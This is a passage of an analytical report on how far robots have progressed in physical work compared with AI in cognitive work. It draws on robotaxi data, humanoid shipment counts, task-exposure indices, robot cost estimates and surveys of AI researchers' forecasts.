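In an earlier test, DYNA-1 folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a success rate of 99.4%. DYNA put the robot's speed at about 60% of a person's. The robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, so that figure implies that a person would take about a minute per napkin. Unless the fold was elaborate, the figure overstates the robot's relative speed.

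Laundries can also arrange the work to suit the machine. Planet Laundry, a trade magazine, describes DYNA's arms working alongside a laundry's existing feeders and folding lines. The towels arrive in large numbers and are much alike, whereas a household's washing might include a fitted sheet, a child's tights and a buttoned shirt. Rivière and Denain therefore still classed laundry folding as being at the laboratory stage, despite DYNA's success. No company had yet sold a robot that folds the full range of ordinary clothes.

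Robots that deliver food do not have to handle objects as much. Uber Eats has used wheeled robots in parts of Japan for about two years, and Just Eat uses four-legged ones in the United Kingdom. Wing and Zipline deliver by drone in a few American cities. The wheeled robots travel at about 7 kilometres an hour and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. Drones meet fewer obstacles. All these services cover small areas, so Rivière and Denain class them as pilot projects.

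Underwater inspection is further along, although the setting is much more hostile. Hydrus, a small $45,000 submersible, can film pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, where a company would otherwise send divers or a remotely operated vehicle. Because it only has to film, drifting a little off course does no harm. Its maker reports cost savings of up to 75% on some jobs but publishes no reliability figures. Rivière and Denain infer a reliability "well above 99%" from the fact that several organisations have used such vehicles for years. Continued use shows that the vehicles are worth the money, but customers might well accept lower reliability if the alternative is a team of divers.

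### Robotaxis from first tests to present scale

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of the delay between a demonstration and a commercial service. Waymo, which began as a Google project, has the longest record.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon University car steers itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego while researchers work the pedals |
| 2009 | Google starts testing self-driving cars on public roads in California, with a person ready to take over |
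| 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel |
| 2018 | Waymo opens a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, with safety drivers |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix |
| 2023 | California allows Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour |
| 2024 | Waymo opens its San Francisco service to everyone |
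| October 2026 | Waymo has about 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas |

The length of the delay depends on which demonstration one counts from. The public could first hail a driverless car 25 years after the drive to San Diego, 11 years after Google's first road tests, and five years after the ride in Austin. Growing to 4,000 cars took another six years.

Much of that time went into rare situations. The researchers steered the 1995 car for about 50 miles, but a taxi with no driver has to handle such stretches itself. One serious accident can also end a company's robotaxi work. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the work the following year.

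Waymo's cars now cover about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The service operates in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), but is still concentrated in a few of them. A Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) shows over 2,100 of the cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and a few dozen each in Denver and San Antonio.

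The most detailed figures come from California, where the state regulator collects them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million Waymo rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But that pace was only about 8% above the weekly peak in April. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and ridership fell over the summer. In the third quarter, the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger.

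The cars also still need human help. Between July and September, Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, a car would need help about once in ten hours of driving, whereas the robot arms in Positronic's test needed it every four minutes. The rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so for now a larger fleet will need proportionally more remote help.

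A slow start does not rule out rapid expansion later. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. If it succeeds, it will add 16,000 cars in 14 months, after taking 17 years to reach its first 4,000. Waymo is already expanding its coverage quickly, adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week in October, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

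### Humanoids in factories and homes

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage, but manufacturers are shipping far more of them than before. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments in 2024 at about 2,500. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2025.

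Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots have been shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares Counterpoint's count with one of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China. The organisations probably define humanoids differently, since some models have wheels and others are little more than toys. All the counts indicate very fast growth.

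Most of these robots do not replace workers. According to Counterpoint, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to service and guidance, such as helping customers in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. By comparison, Rachman and colleagues note that factories use around five million older industrial robots.

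The share of humanoid robots going to research and education, performances and government data-collection centres fell from 83.8% in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported in ifeng's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). A humanoid that produces training data may lead to useful work later, but for now it usually creates a job for its operator.

Humanoids in factories mostly do a few repetitive tasks. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, has installed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. If accurate, this is impressive, because the connectors are attached to flexible cables that twist and sag. But the ports are easy to reach and the task is repetitive.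 Cable work inside a cramped PC case is still at the laboratory stage.

It is less clear how many factory humanoids are past the trial stage. The Chinese industry report that claimed 40,000 shipments also described "routine deployment", but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) mentions the same shipments alongside robots working on trial factory lines. A shipment count can't show how many robots are in regular use, because it includes robots standing in showrooms as well as those working two shifts a day.

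The shipment figures also don't separate robots that work unaided from those under remote control. The evidence on teleoperation comes from individual companies. Tau's cleaning robots depend entirely on remote operators, and 1X's NEO depends on them for unfamiliar chores. Loki Robotics' wheeled cleaning robots fall in between. Rivière and Denain relay the company's account that its machines had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. It is impossible to say how much labour the robots saved without knowing how many hours the operators worked.

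Manufacturers have begun to sell humanoids for the home, but mostly not for housework. IDC describes small, cheap models that Chinese families buy online for companionship and children's education. These robots need to talk and move about safely, but they can succeed commercially without handling household objects.

### Controlled settings and harmless errors

Rivière and Denain conclude that robots work unaided where people control the setting or where small errors do little harm. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Mining companies run thousands of driverless trucks at remote sites, where they can keep other traffic away. Cooking has neither advantage, since kitchens and ingredients vary and burnt food cannot be restored.

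Some physical tasks were automated well before some cognitive ones. Welding robots, for example, came long before chatbots. Because physical tasks are automated at very different times, a forecast should not be read as if one date applied to all of them. The date for the last tasks depends on when robots can work in homes, building sites and other places that people cannot easily rearrange. The claim that knowledge work will be automated before manual work can still hold, because it concerns only these last tasks.

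Rivière and Denain describe the view that more dexterous robots would add little to factories, which have already divided their work between specialised machines and people who mainly think. The opposing view is that flexible robots would let small firms automate work for which a custom assembly line is too expensive. Construction could gain more than manufacturing, because its productivity has barely grown in decades. But building sites change every day, and robots so far do only individual tasks such as bricklaying, demolition and surveying.

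Robotaxis only partly fit the pattern of robots working best in orderly settings where mistakes do little harm. Lanes, signs and traffic rules impose some order on a street, and a car can safely be a few centimetres out of position, but misjudging a pedestrian can be fatal. Waymo's expansion shows that a company can make a robot work despite that risk if it has enough time and money and can choose where to start.

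Most of the other evidence comes from companies trying to sell robots. Hubbard could calculate how often Waymo's cars need help because California requires the company to report the data. No comparable public record exists for humanoid robots in homes or factories, and a company that doesn't disclose its remote operators will seem closer to full automation than it is.

The robotaxi delay is an uncertain guide to how long other robots will take. Taxis needed permission from regulators and had to be extremely safe from the first day, whereas a laundry can try out a towel-folding arm and switch it off if it does badly. DYNA announced its first model in spring 2025, and by the following February its robots had folded 200,000 towels for paying clients. Robot developers also have much better learning methods than Google had in 2009. On the other hand, a robot housekeeper would have to do dozens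 of jobs in rooms its maker has never seen, while a taxi does one job on roads its maker has mapped in advance. A housekeeping robot strong enough to carry a full laundry basket could also injure a child.

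## Inventories of work tasks and the cost of robots

Rivière and Denain's 14 tasks are a tiny sample of paid work. To estimate how much of the whole economy could be automated, researchers usually start with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 900 occupations into some 19,000 tasks.

Researchers score how well a technology could do each task, then combine the scores into a measure of each occupation's exposure. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that the technology could perform, whether or not anyone uses it that way. To get a national figure, they weight tasks by hours and occupations by number of workers. For example, if machines could do 30% of the hours worked by one million cashiers and 10% of the hours worked by three million cleaners, exposure across the two groups would be 15%.

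O\*NET lists what workers do but contains little information about where they do it, and the same repair may be easy for a robot at a factory bench and very hard in an attic. Adding up tasks also ignores how they depend on each other. A machine that can do four of a job's five tasks may save nothing if a worker still has to be there for the fifth.

### How the ranking reversed

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published the best-known early ranking in 2013. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then used an algorithm to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on nine O\*NET characteristics such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk, including most jobs in transport, production and office support. They gave short-order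 cooks a 94% chance of automation and mathematicians about 5%.

Ten years later, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked people and GPT-4, a language model, to score the O\*NET tasks. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes. The researchers estimated that 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% could see at least half affected. On their broadest measure, all of a mathematician's tasks were exposed, while none of a short-order cook's tasks were.

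This reversal arose partly because Frey and Osborne considered any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, whereas Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models, which cannot do physical work. The cooks' score of zero therefore does not indicate when robots will be able to cook. The change for mathematicians is more informative, because both studies assessed whether computers could do the same intellectual work. Many clerical jobs ranked high in both studies.

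Some later indices also use scoring rules that partly determine the result for manual work. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) scores 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the harm a failure could do. Any activity in which a failure could injure or kill someone gets an automation score of zero, however well a machine can do it. The paper rates data scientists as highly exposed, at about 0.7 out of 1, and physical trades as very resistant. The rule guarantees some of that resistance, because mistakes in work such as roofing or power line repair can kill someone.

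### Schaal's index

Jacob Schaal wanted an index that would not go out of date with each new model, so he scored tasks on lasting characteristics instead of current abilities. He took these from Erdil's theory of why some skills are harder to automate. Each task gets a score from 0 to 2 on four of them:

- **Performance variance (PV):** how widely people differ in how well they do the task, used as a sign that the skill evolved recently.
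- **Tacit knowledge (TK):** how far the task depends on intuition and experience that people find hard to put into words.
- **Data abundance (DA):** how much digital training data exists for the task.
- **Algorithmic gap (AG):** whether the brain has a better built-in method for the task than neural networks do.

The exposure E of occupation j is the weighted average over its tasks i:

E_j = Σ wᵢ × ¼(PVᵢ + TKᵢ + DAᵢ + AGᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

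The weight w is 2 for tasks that O\*NET classes as core to the occupation and 1 for the rest. Suppose a job has one core task with an average score of 1.5 and one non-core task with an average of 0.5. Its exposure is (2 × 1.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 1.17 out of 2.

Schaal averaged scores from three AI models: OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Management, science and other technical occupations came out as the most exposed groups, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as the least. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, while riggers and power-line repairers were at the bottom.

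The index has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. It is negatively related to Frey and Osborne's ranking once Schaal controls for the other indices.

### Whether AI raters can confirm the theory

Schaal's results match Erdil's predictions closely, but they would do so even if the theory were wrong, because the prompt told the raters to look for the characteristics that Erdil associates with easy automation. The raters then gave high scores to the occupations that Erdil had named. At most, this shows that the theory implies the ranking Erdil said it did.

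The prompt gave debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data, and Schaal warns that such examples may have raised the scores for software work. He doubts that they explain the whole pattern, because software engineers are not among the most exposed occupations. The models' training data probably also included discussions of Moravec's paradox, so the models could repeat it without assessing the task.

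The scores from o4-mini and Claude had a correlation of 0.81, but this is only modest reassurance that they are accurate, because models trained on similar text can share mistakes. Gemini's scores seemed to depend on job titles, with high scores for pharmacy, library and forest technicians alike. Gemini also returned usable answers only about 60% of the time.

Human experts often agree with AI raters too. Gao and Huang asked 31 experts to score 100 of their activities. The rank correlation with the AI scores was 0.88 for technical feasibility, but only 0.53 to 0.57 for risk. An AI model may therefore be a cheap substitute for a panel of experts, but such panels can be wrong, as shown by the low risk Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians.

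Testing the scores properly requires comparing them with what machines later did. Schaal cites one such comparison for Eloundou and colleagues' index, which has a correlation above 0.7 with how people use Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. This supports the scores for cognitive tasks but doesn't test those for physical tasks, because a chatbot can't do physical work.

### What robots can already do

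To include physical work, a study has to score robots directly. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) did this by rating how well existing robots could do every task on the O\*NET list. It defined robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act.

The researchers distinguished three levels according to where a robot can do the task, as 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, explains:

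| Setting in which a robot can do the task | Example |
|---|---|
| Only a place designed for robots | A factory assembly line |
| A fairly orderly workplace | A warehouse |
| An unpredictable environment | A public road |

Physical tasks take up 46% of US working hours. Robots can do 74% of that work in at least one of these settings, which comes to 34% of all working hours. They need a restricted setting for most of it. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even under tightly controlled conditions.

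Schaal found that exposure to AI tends to rise with wages, whereas workers exposed to robots are more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less.

Anthropic estimates that robots or language models could do about 80% of all work, measured by hours. If language models account for everything in that total that robots do not, they cover 46% of working hours, or about 85% of non-physical work. Robots could do 74% of physical work, so physical work seems only slightly behind when measured by exposure alone.

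The gap in cost is far larger. Anthropic found that robots are cost-competitive, meaning they cost no more than a human worker, for only 0.3% of all job tasks. Packing is one of the few occupations where they are. Welding is more typical, because robots with cameras can weld, but the job also involves moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the joints. According to 최, automating the whole job would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

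Anthropic also compared its scores with historical data and found that, over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. This is better evidence than agreement between raters, but anyone scoring the robots of the 1980s already knows which jobs they replaced, which could bias the scores.

Robots still cannot do 26% of physical work. Each year, they have become able to do about 2% of the work that was previously beyond them. At that rate, the share they cannot do would take about 34 years to halve and more than 80 to fall to 5%. At 20% a year, it would fall to 5% in about seven years. The historical rate mostly predates robots that learn from large datasets, so it is a poor guide to future progress if the newer methods keep improving.

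### The 40-year projection

Anthropic projects that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, by about 3% a year. After 40 years of this, a robot would cost 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of today's price. The projection therefore implies that a 70% price cut would make robots competitive for a tenth of job tasks. The date depends almost entirely on how quickly that cut arrives:

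| Yearly fall in price | Years until robots cost 30% of today's price |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 5.5 |

최 reports that a 20% cut in robot prices would raise the share of working hours in which robots can compete with humans on cost to only 0.8%, because robots are still much too expensive for most of the work they can do. Robot welding costs five times as much as human welding, so its price would have to fall by 80% to match. That would take 53 years if the price fell by 3% a year and just over seven years if it fell by 20% a year.

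The price of humanoids will probably fall faster than 3% a year, because most of the robots behind the historical trend were mature products, while manufacturers have only just begun to make humanoids in large numbers. Production costs often fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If that percentage were 10 and output doubled twice a year, costs would fall by 19% a year. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year by Counterpoint's count, which is about that pace, but no industry can sustain such growth for long.

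Current prices are a poor guide to the trend because the machines differ so much. Agility Robotics plans to charge about $200,000 for the next version of Digit, its warehouse humanoid, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). That is ten times the price of 1X's NEO. The average price might fall only because more people are buying small robots that cannot lift a crate.

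The purchase price is also only half of what Digit costs over five years. A customer would pay another $20,000 for deployment and about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, for a total of $400,000. Even if Agility gave the robot away, the total would fall by only half, so a 70% cut would require much cheaper upkeep as well.

Making a robot faster can reduce the cost of its work more quickly than falling hardware prices do. Huxiu describes a robot from the Chinese company Robotera that handled about 100 items an hour when it arrived at a logistics centre. After half a year of adjustment it handled 1,200, as many as a skilled worker. This cut the hardware cost per item by 92%. If hardware prices fell by 3% a year, the same reduction would take more than 80 years. The comparison overstates the benefit of faster work, since the robot started out badly adjusted and the calculation leaves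 out the engineers' time. The company cannot expect another twelvefold gain, but other slow robots may have a lot of room to improve.

Rising wages also make robots more competitive. Agility assumes that the cost of a warehouse worker will rise by 5% a year. If wages rose at that rate while robot prices fell by 3% a year, the cost of a robot relative to a worker would fall to 30% of its present level in about 15 years.

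For the next few years, 3% looks too slow for humanoids, at least in cost per item handled. A steady 20% is possible, but the only evidence for it is one good result at one site and a production boom that has just begun.

### What an hour of robot labour costs

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to over $35. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to which costs the estimates include. The lowest figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software, network and maintenance but not the robot itself. JPMorgan's estimate is $10 to $12, and the highest figures come from early deployments.

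For an employer, the useful figure is the cost of getting as much work done as a person does in an hour:

cost = (C / H + a × w) / s

Here C is everything the customer pays over the robot's life, and H is the number of hours it works in that time. The robot needs a fraction a of the time of an attendant paid w an hour, and it works at s times a person's speed. The table applies the formula to Digit, which costs $400,000 over five years. Attendants cost $30.50 an hour, Agility's figure for a warehouse worker including overheads.

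| Hours worked in five years | Speed compared with a person | Attendants | Cost of one worker-hour of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,000 | Same | None | $13 |
| 31,000 | Half | None | $26 |
| 31,000 | Half | One per ten robots | $32 |
| 20,000 | Half | One per ten robots | $46 |
| 10,000 | Half | One per ten robots | $86 |

The first row uses Agility's own assumptions, in which Digit works about 120 hours a week for five years. The half-speed assumption comes from JPMorgan's estimate that about two humanoids match one worker. With one attendant for every ten robots, Digit would cost slightly more than the person it replaced. On a single shift, it would cost almost three times as much.

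Agility says customers can recover the robot's purchase price in 1.1 years. Huxiu points out that this figure excludes deployment and upkeep. Including both lengthens the payback to about 1.4 years at full human speed and 3.7 years at half speed. At full speed but only one shift a day, payback would take almost nine years, and the robot is expected to last only five.

Nobody outside these companies can properly check the assumptions. Figure's humanoid robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and moved over 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory, but the published results omit the robots' cost and how often people intervened. Huxiu found no project that had disclosed all four of its price, working hours, human interventions and savings.

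The humanoid robot Digit's first commercial site is a warehouse in Georgia that the logistics company GXO runs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes the job as lifting plastic crates from mobile robots onto a conveyor. GXO signed a multi-year contract in June 2024 after a trial, and the robots have since moved over 100,000 crates.

钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) calculates that Digit took about 17 months to reach this milestone, averaging 196 crates a day, and estimates that one person could move that many in a single shift. By its calculations, even if the customer rents the robot and runs it for 20 hours every day, each crate would cost 2.3 times as much as with a human worker if Digit does a fifth of a person's work per hour, and 6.9 times as much if it does a fifteenth.

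Those speeds are guesses, and the daily average may understate how fast the robot can work. It may have spent much of its time waiting for crates, or GXO may have used it for only a few hours a day. The customer still pays for the idle time, so a low daily total makes each crate expensive to move, whatever the robot's top speed.

The same calculation gives a very different result for a cheap home robot. If NEO lasted five years and did two hours of chores a day, its $20,000 price would come to about $5.50 an hour. If it worked at a fifth of a person's speed, the housework a person does in an hour would cost about $27, excluding repairs, electricity and remote operators. That is less than the $30 an hour that Tau charges for cleaning. In homes, the main obstacle is that robots cannot yet do most chores reliably without help.

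### Why robots do so little of what they can do

Anthropic's 74% seems hard to reconcile with Rivière and Denain's finding that only one of 11 manipulation tasks had reached a pilot or commercial use. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Anthropic included tasks that robots can do only in a purpose-built setting, whereas Rivière and Denain looked for robots that can handle varied objects and places. Anthropic also weighted its figure by working hours, so common jobs such as driving count heavily, while Rivière and Denain's list gives warehouse picking and IKEA furniture assembly equal weight.

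A task can therefore count as possible for a robot even if most of the people who do it work in places where no robot could. For example, a robot might be able to tighten bolts on an assembly line but be unable to help a mechanic working under a tractor. Employers can sometimes move the work to a more suitable place, but a hospital can't move patient care to a factory.

Robots can do 34% of all work, measured by hours, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of tasks. Anthropic expects regulation and customers' preferences to limit automation further.

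Even a robot that is cheap enough has to be built and sold. Agility, one of the best-known humanoid companies, had sales of $1.8 million in 2025, and 钛媒体 reports that only about $650,000 of that came from unrelated customers. At the planned rental rate for the new model, $8,500 a month, $650,000 would pay for about six robots for a year. According to Crowe, Agility hopes to deploy about 800 of them in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. If all 25,000 worked at human speed for 120 hours a week, they would do the work of about 78,000 full-time employees, a very small part of the labour market. Larger manufacturers could produce far more robots.

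### What employment data show so far

For decades, machines mostly displaced manual workers. Schaal cites a study in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US regions with more and fewer industrial robots. They found that one additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In American factories, production jobs fell by 244,000 between 2015 and 2025, while management and business jobs rose by 358,000, according to International Business Times' *American Factories Are Hiring Again. But The Jobs They're Offering Are Changing* (2026).

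Across the US economy, white-collar work has recently done worse than other work. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the effects of AI may be showing up as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment. If so, layoff figures would not include the people affected, because they were never hired.

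If AI were automating cognitive work first, we would expect this pattern, but the timing fits that explanation poorly. In April 2023, ChatGPT was less than five months old and could not have replaced many office workers. Interest rates had risen sharply over the previous year, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may have prolonged a slump that something else started. The estimate of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its earlier rate.

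In a separate study of language models, Anthropic warns that trade policy and the business cycle can obscure AI's effect on total employment. Researchers try to avoid this problem by comparing jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones over the same period. Schaal cites two such studies. In one, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, concentrated where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. In the other, companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of early-career workers by 22% from 2023.

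These comparisons are stronger evidence than a national trend, although companies that adopt AI may have been looking for ways to cut staff anyway. Anthropic combined measures of what AI can do with how people use it and, according to CBS News, found "limited evidence that AI has affected employment to date" and only suggestive signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations.

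It is too early to look for a similar effect from humanoid robots. About 4,000 of those shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses. Even if every one had gone to the United States and replaced a full-time worker, the jobs lost would have equaled less than 0.1% of the 4.4 million jobs added outside white-collar work.

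## Surveys and dated forecasts

Exposure scores and robot prices can be used to estimate when physical work will be automated only with an assumption about how fast robots will improve. Survey respondents give dates directly, but few surveys separate cognitive from physical work. In the best-known surveys, AI researchers expected robots to do several physical tasks before AI could do research mathematics, but AI did research mathematics first.

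### Forecasts for individual tasks

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round. In that round, 352 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences responded, and a few dozen of them estimated when AI would be able to do each task. The table shows when, according to their combined answers, AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each task.

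| Task | 50% chance by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold towels and T-shirts, but in February no robot on sale could fold the full range of clothes |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | By February, robots had done only fragments of a similar task, assembling IKEA furniture |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | Robots have beaten the human record for 1,500 metres, on a track |
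| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a student mathematics competition | 2050 | AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is far harder |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2060 | AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with a mathematician |

The researchers were too optimistic about laundry, probably too optimistic about LEGO, and far too pessimistic about mathematics. The 2060 forecast for mathematics now looks decades too late, even though the task requires AI to choose the theorems and work without help, not just produce one great proof. The forecast for running has held up best, and running is the only one of the three physical tasks that doesn't involve manipulating objects.

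The same pattern appeared in October 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers. About 250 of them dated each task. They were to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year of deciding to. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of these tasks within:

- 17 years for installing the electrical wiring in a new home
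- 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper
- 22 years for proving theorems publishable in top journals
- 27 years for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

The surveyed researchers expected robot electricians around 2040, ten years before they expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Three years after the survey, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, while robots were still learning to connect cables inside a PC. The proof may not strictly count, because the survey's task required AI to work without human input and Alpöge contributed.

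Forecasts for whole occupations had the same order. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Europe expected machines to be able to fully replace surgeons in 46 years and AI researchers in 80. Those who had studied in North America said 41 and 124 years, and those who had studied in Asia said 31 and 109. Surgeons still came before AI researchers in the 2023 answers.

Minsky's explanation predicts these mistakes from people who judge a task by how hard it feels. Two or three physical tasks are a small sample, but AI researchers seem to have given Moravec's paradox too little weight on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their forecasts merely repeat it.

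### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The surveys are better known for two questions about work as a whole. One asks about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asks about "full automation of labor", defined as when machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents in the 2022 and 2023 surveys were told to answer both questions based on feasibility, not adoption.

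| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% dates are 77, 104 and 69 years apart. This surprised Grace and colleagues because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could do nearly every job. They suggested several explanations, including that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If that were the whole explanation, the surveys would imply that automation of physical work lags that of knowledge work by about 70 years.

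Another survey result counts against this reading. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The largest group of answers was computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and arts and media (39). Healthcare practitioners include surgeons, but none of the five groups covers construction, repair or cleaning. Most respondents seem to have been thinking of knowledge workers when they gave dates in the next century.

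Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Different people also answered each question, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations, so the 69-year gap is a difference between two groups' forecasts, not one that any one person expected.

Smaller changes in wording also moved the dates a great deal. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version that the 50% date for "every task" was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second.

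The most distant dates also depend on the statistical method. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by 2040, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. People who answered in the second format usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their forecasts for 2116 came from the fitted curves, not from their answers directly.

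Requiring machines to be cheaper than people matters especially for robot forecasts, and could change them a great deal. By Anthropic's estimates, robots can already do most physical work somewhere but are cost-competitive for very few job tasks. In a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser proposed a looser definition of human-level AI that would let a machine cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.

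### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. Two of its questions come closer to separating knowledge work from manual work, because only one includes a robotic task.

The first question is when someone will develop, test and announce a "weakly general" AI system. According to The Decoder, the system must be able to do tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. These include exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, from a picture. A single system must do all the tasks and explain how it works.

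The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), has four main requirements. The system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, and Manifold's copy of the question adds that participants can send images and audio as well as text. Longterm Wiki lists the others:

- assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent
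- scoring at least 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, in a large set of academic questions
- solving at least 90% of the problems in a programming test at the first attempt.

In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 3 September 2027 for the first question, with the middle half of the forecast between September 2026 and November 2029. The median for the second question was 8 November 2030, three years and two months later, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second.

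Robotics may account for only part of the difference between the two forecasts, because the second question also has a harder conversation test and demands more knowledge and programming. The difference is therefore not a forecast of the lag. The robotic task is also narrow. A robot could build the model on a clean bench, with all the parts supplied, and still be unable to repair a tap.

The first question is also a poor measure of cognitive automation. AI was already writing most of the new code at Google and Anthropic when forecasters expected the question to take more than a year to resolve. Some of that delay may reflect that developers have little reason to put one system through this particular set of tests.

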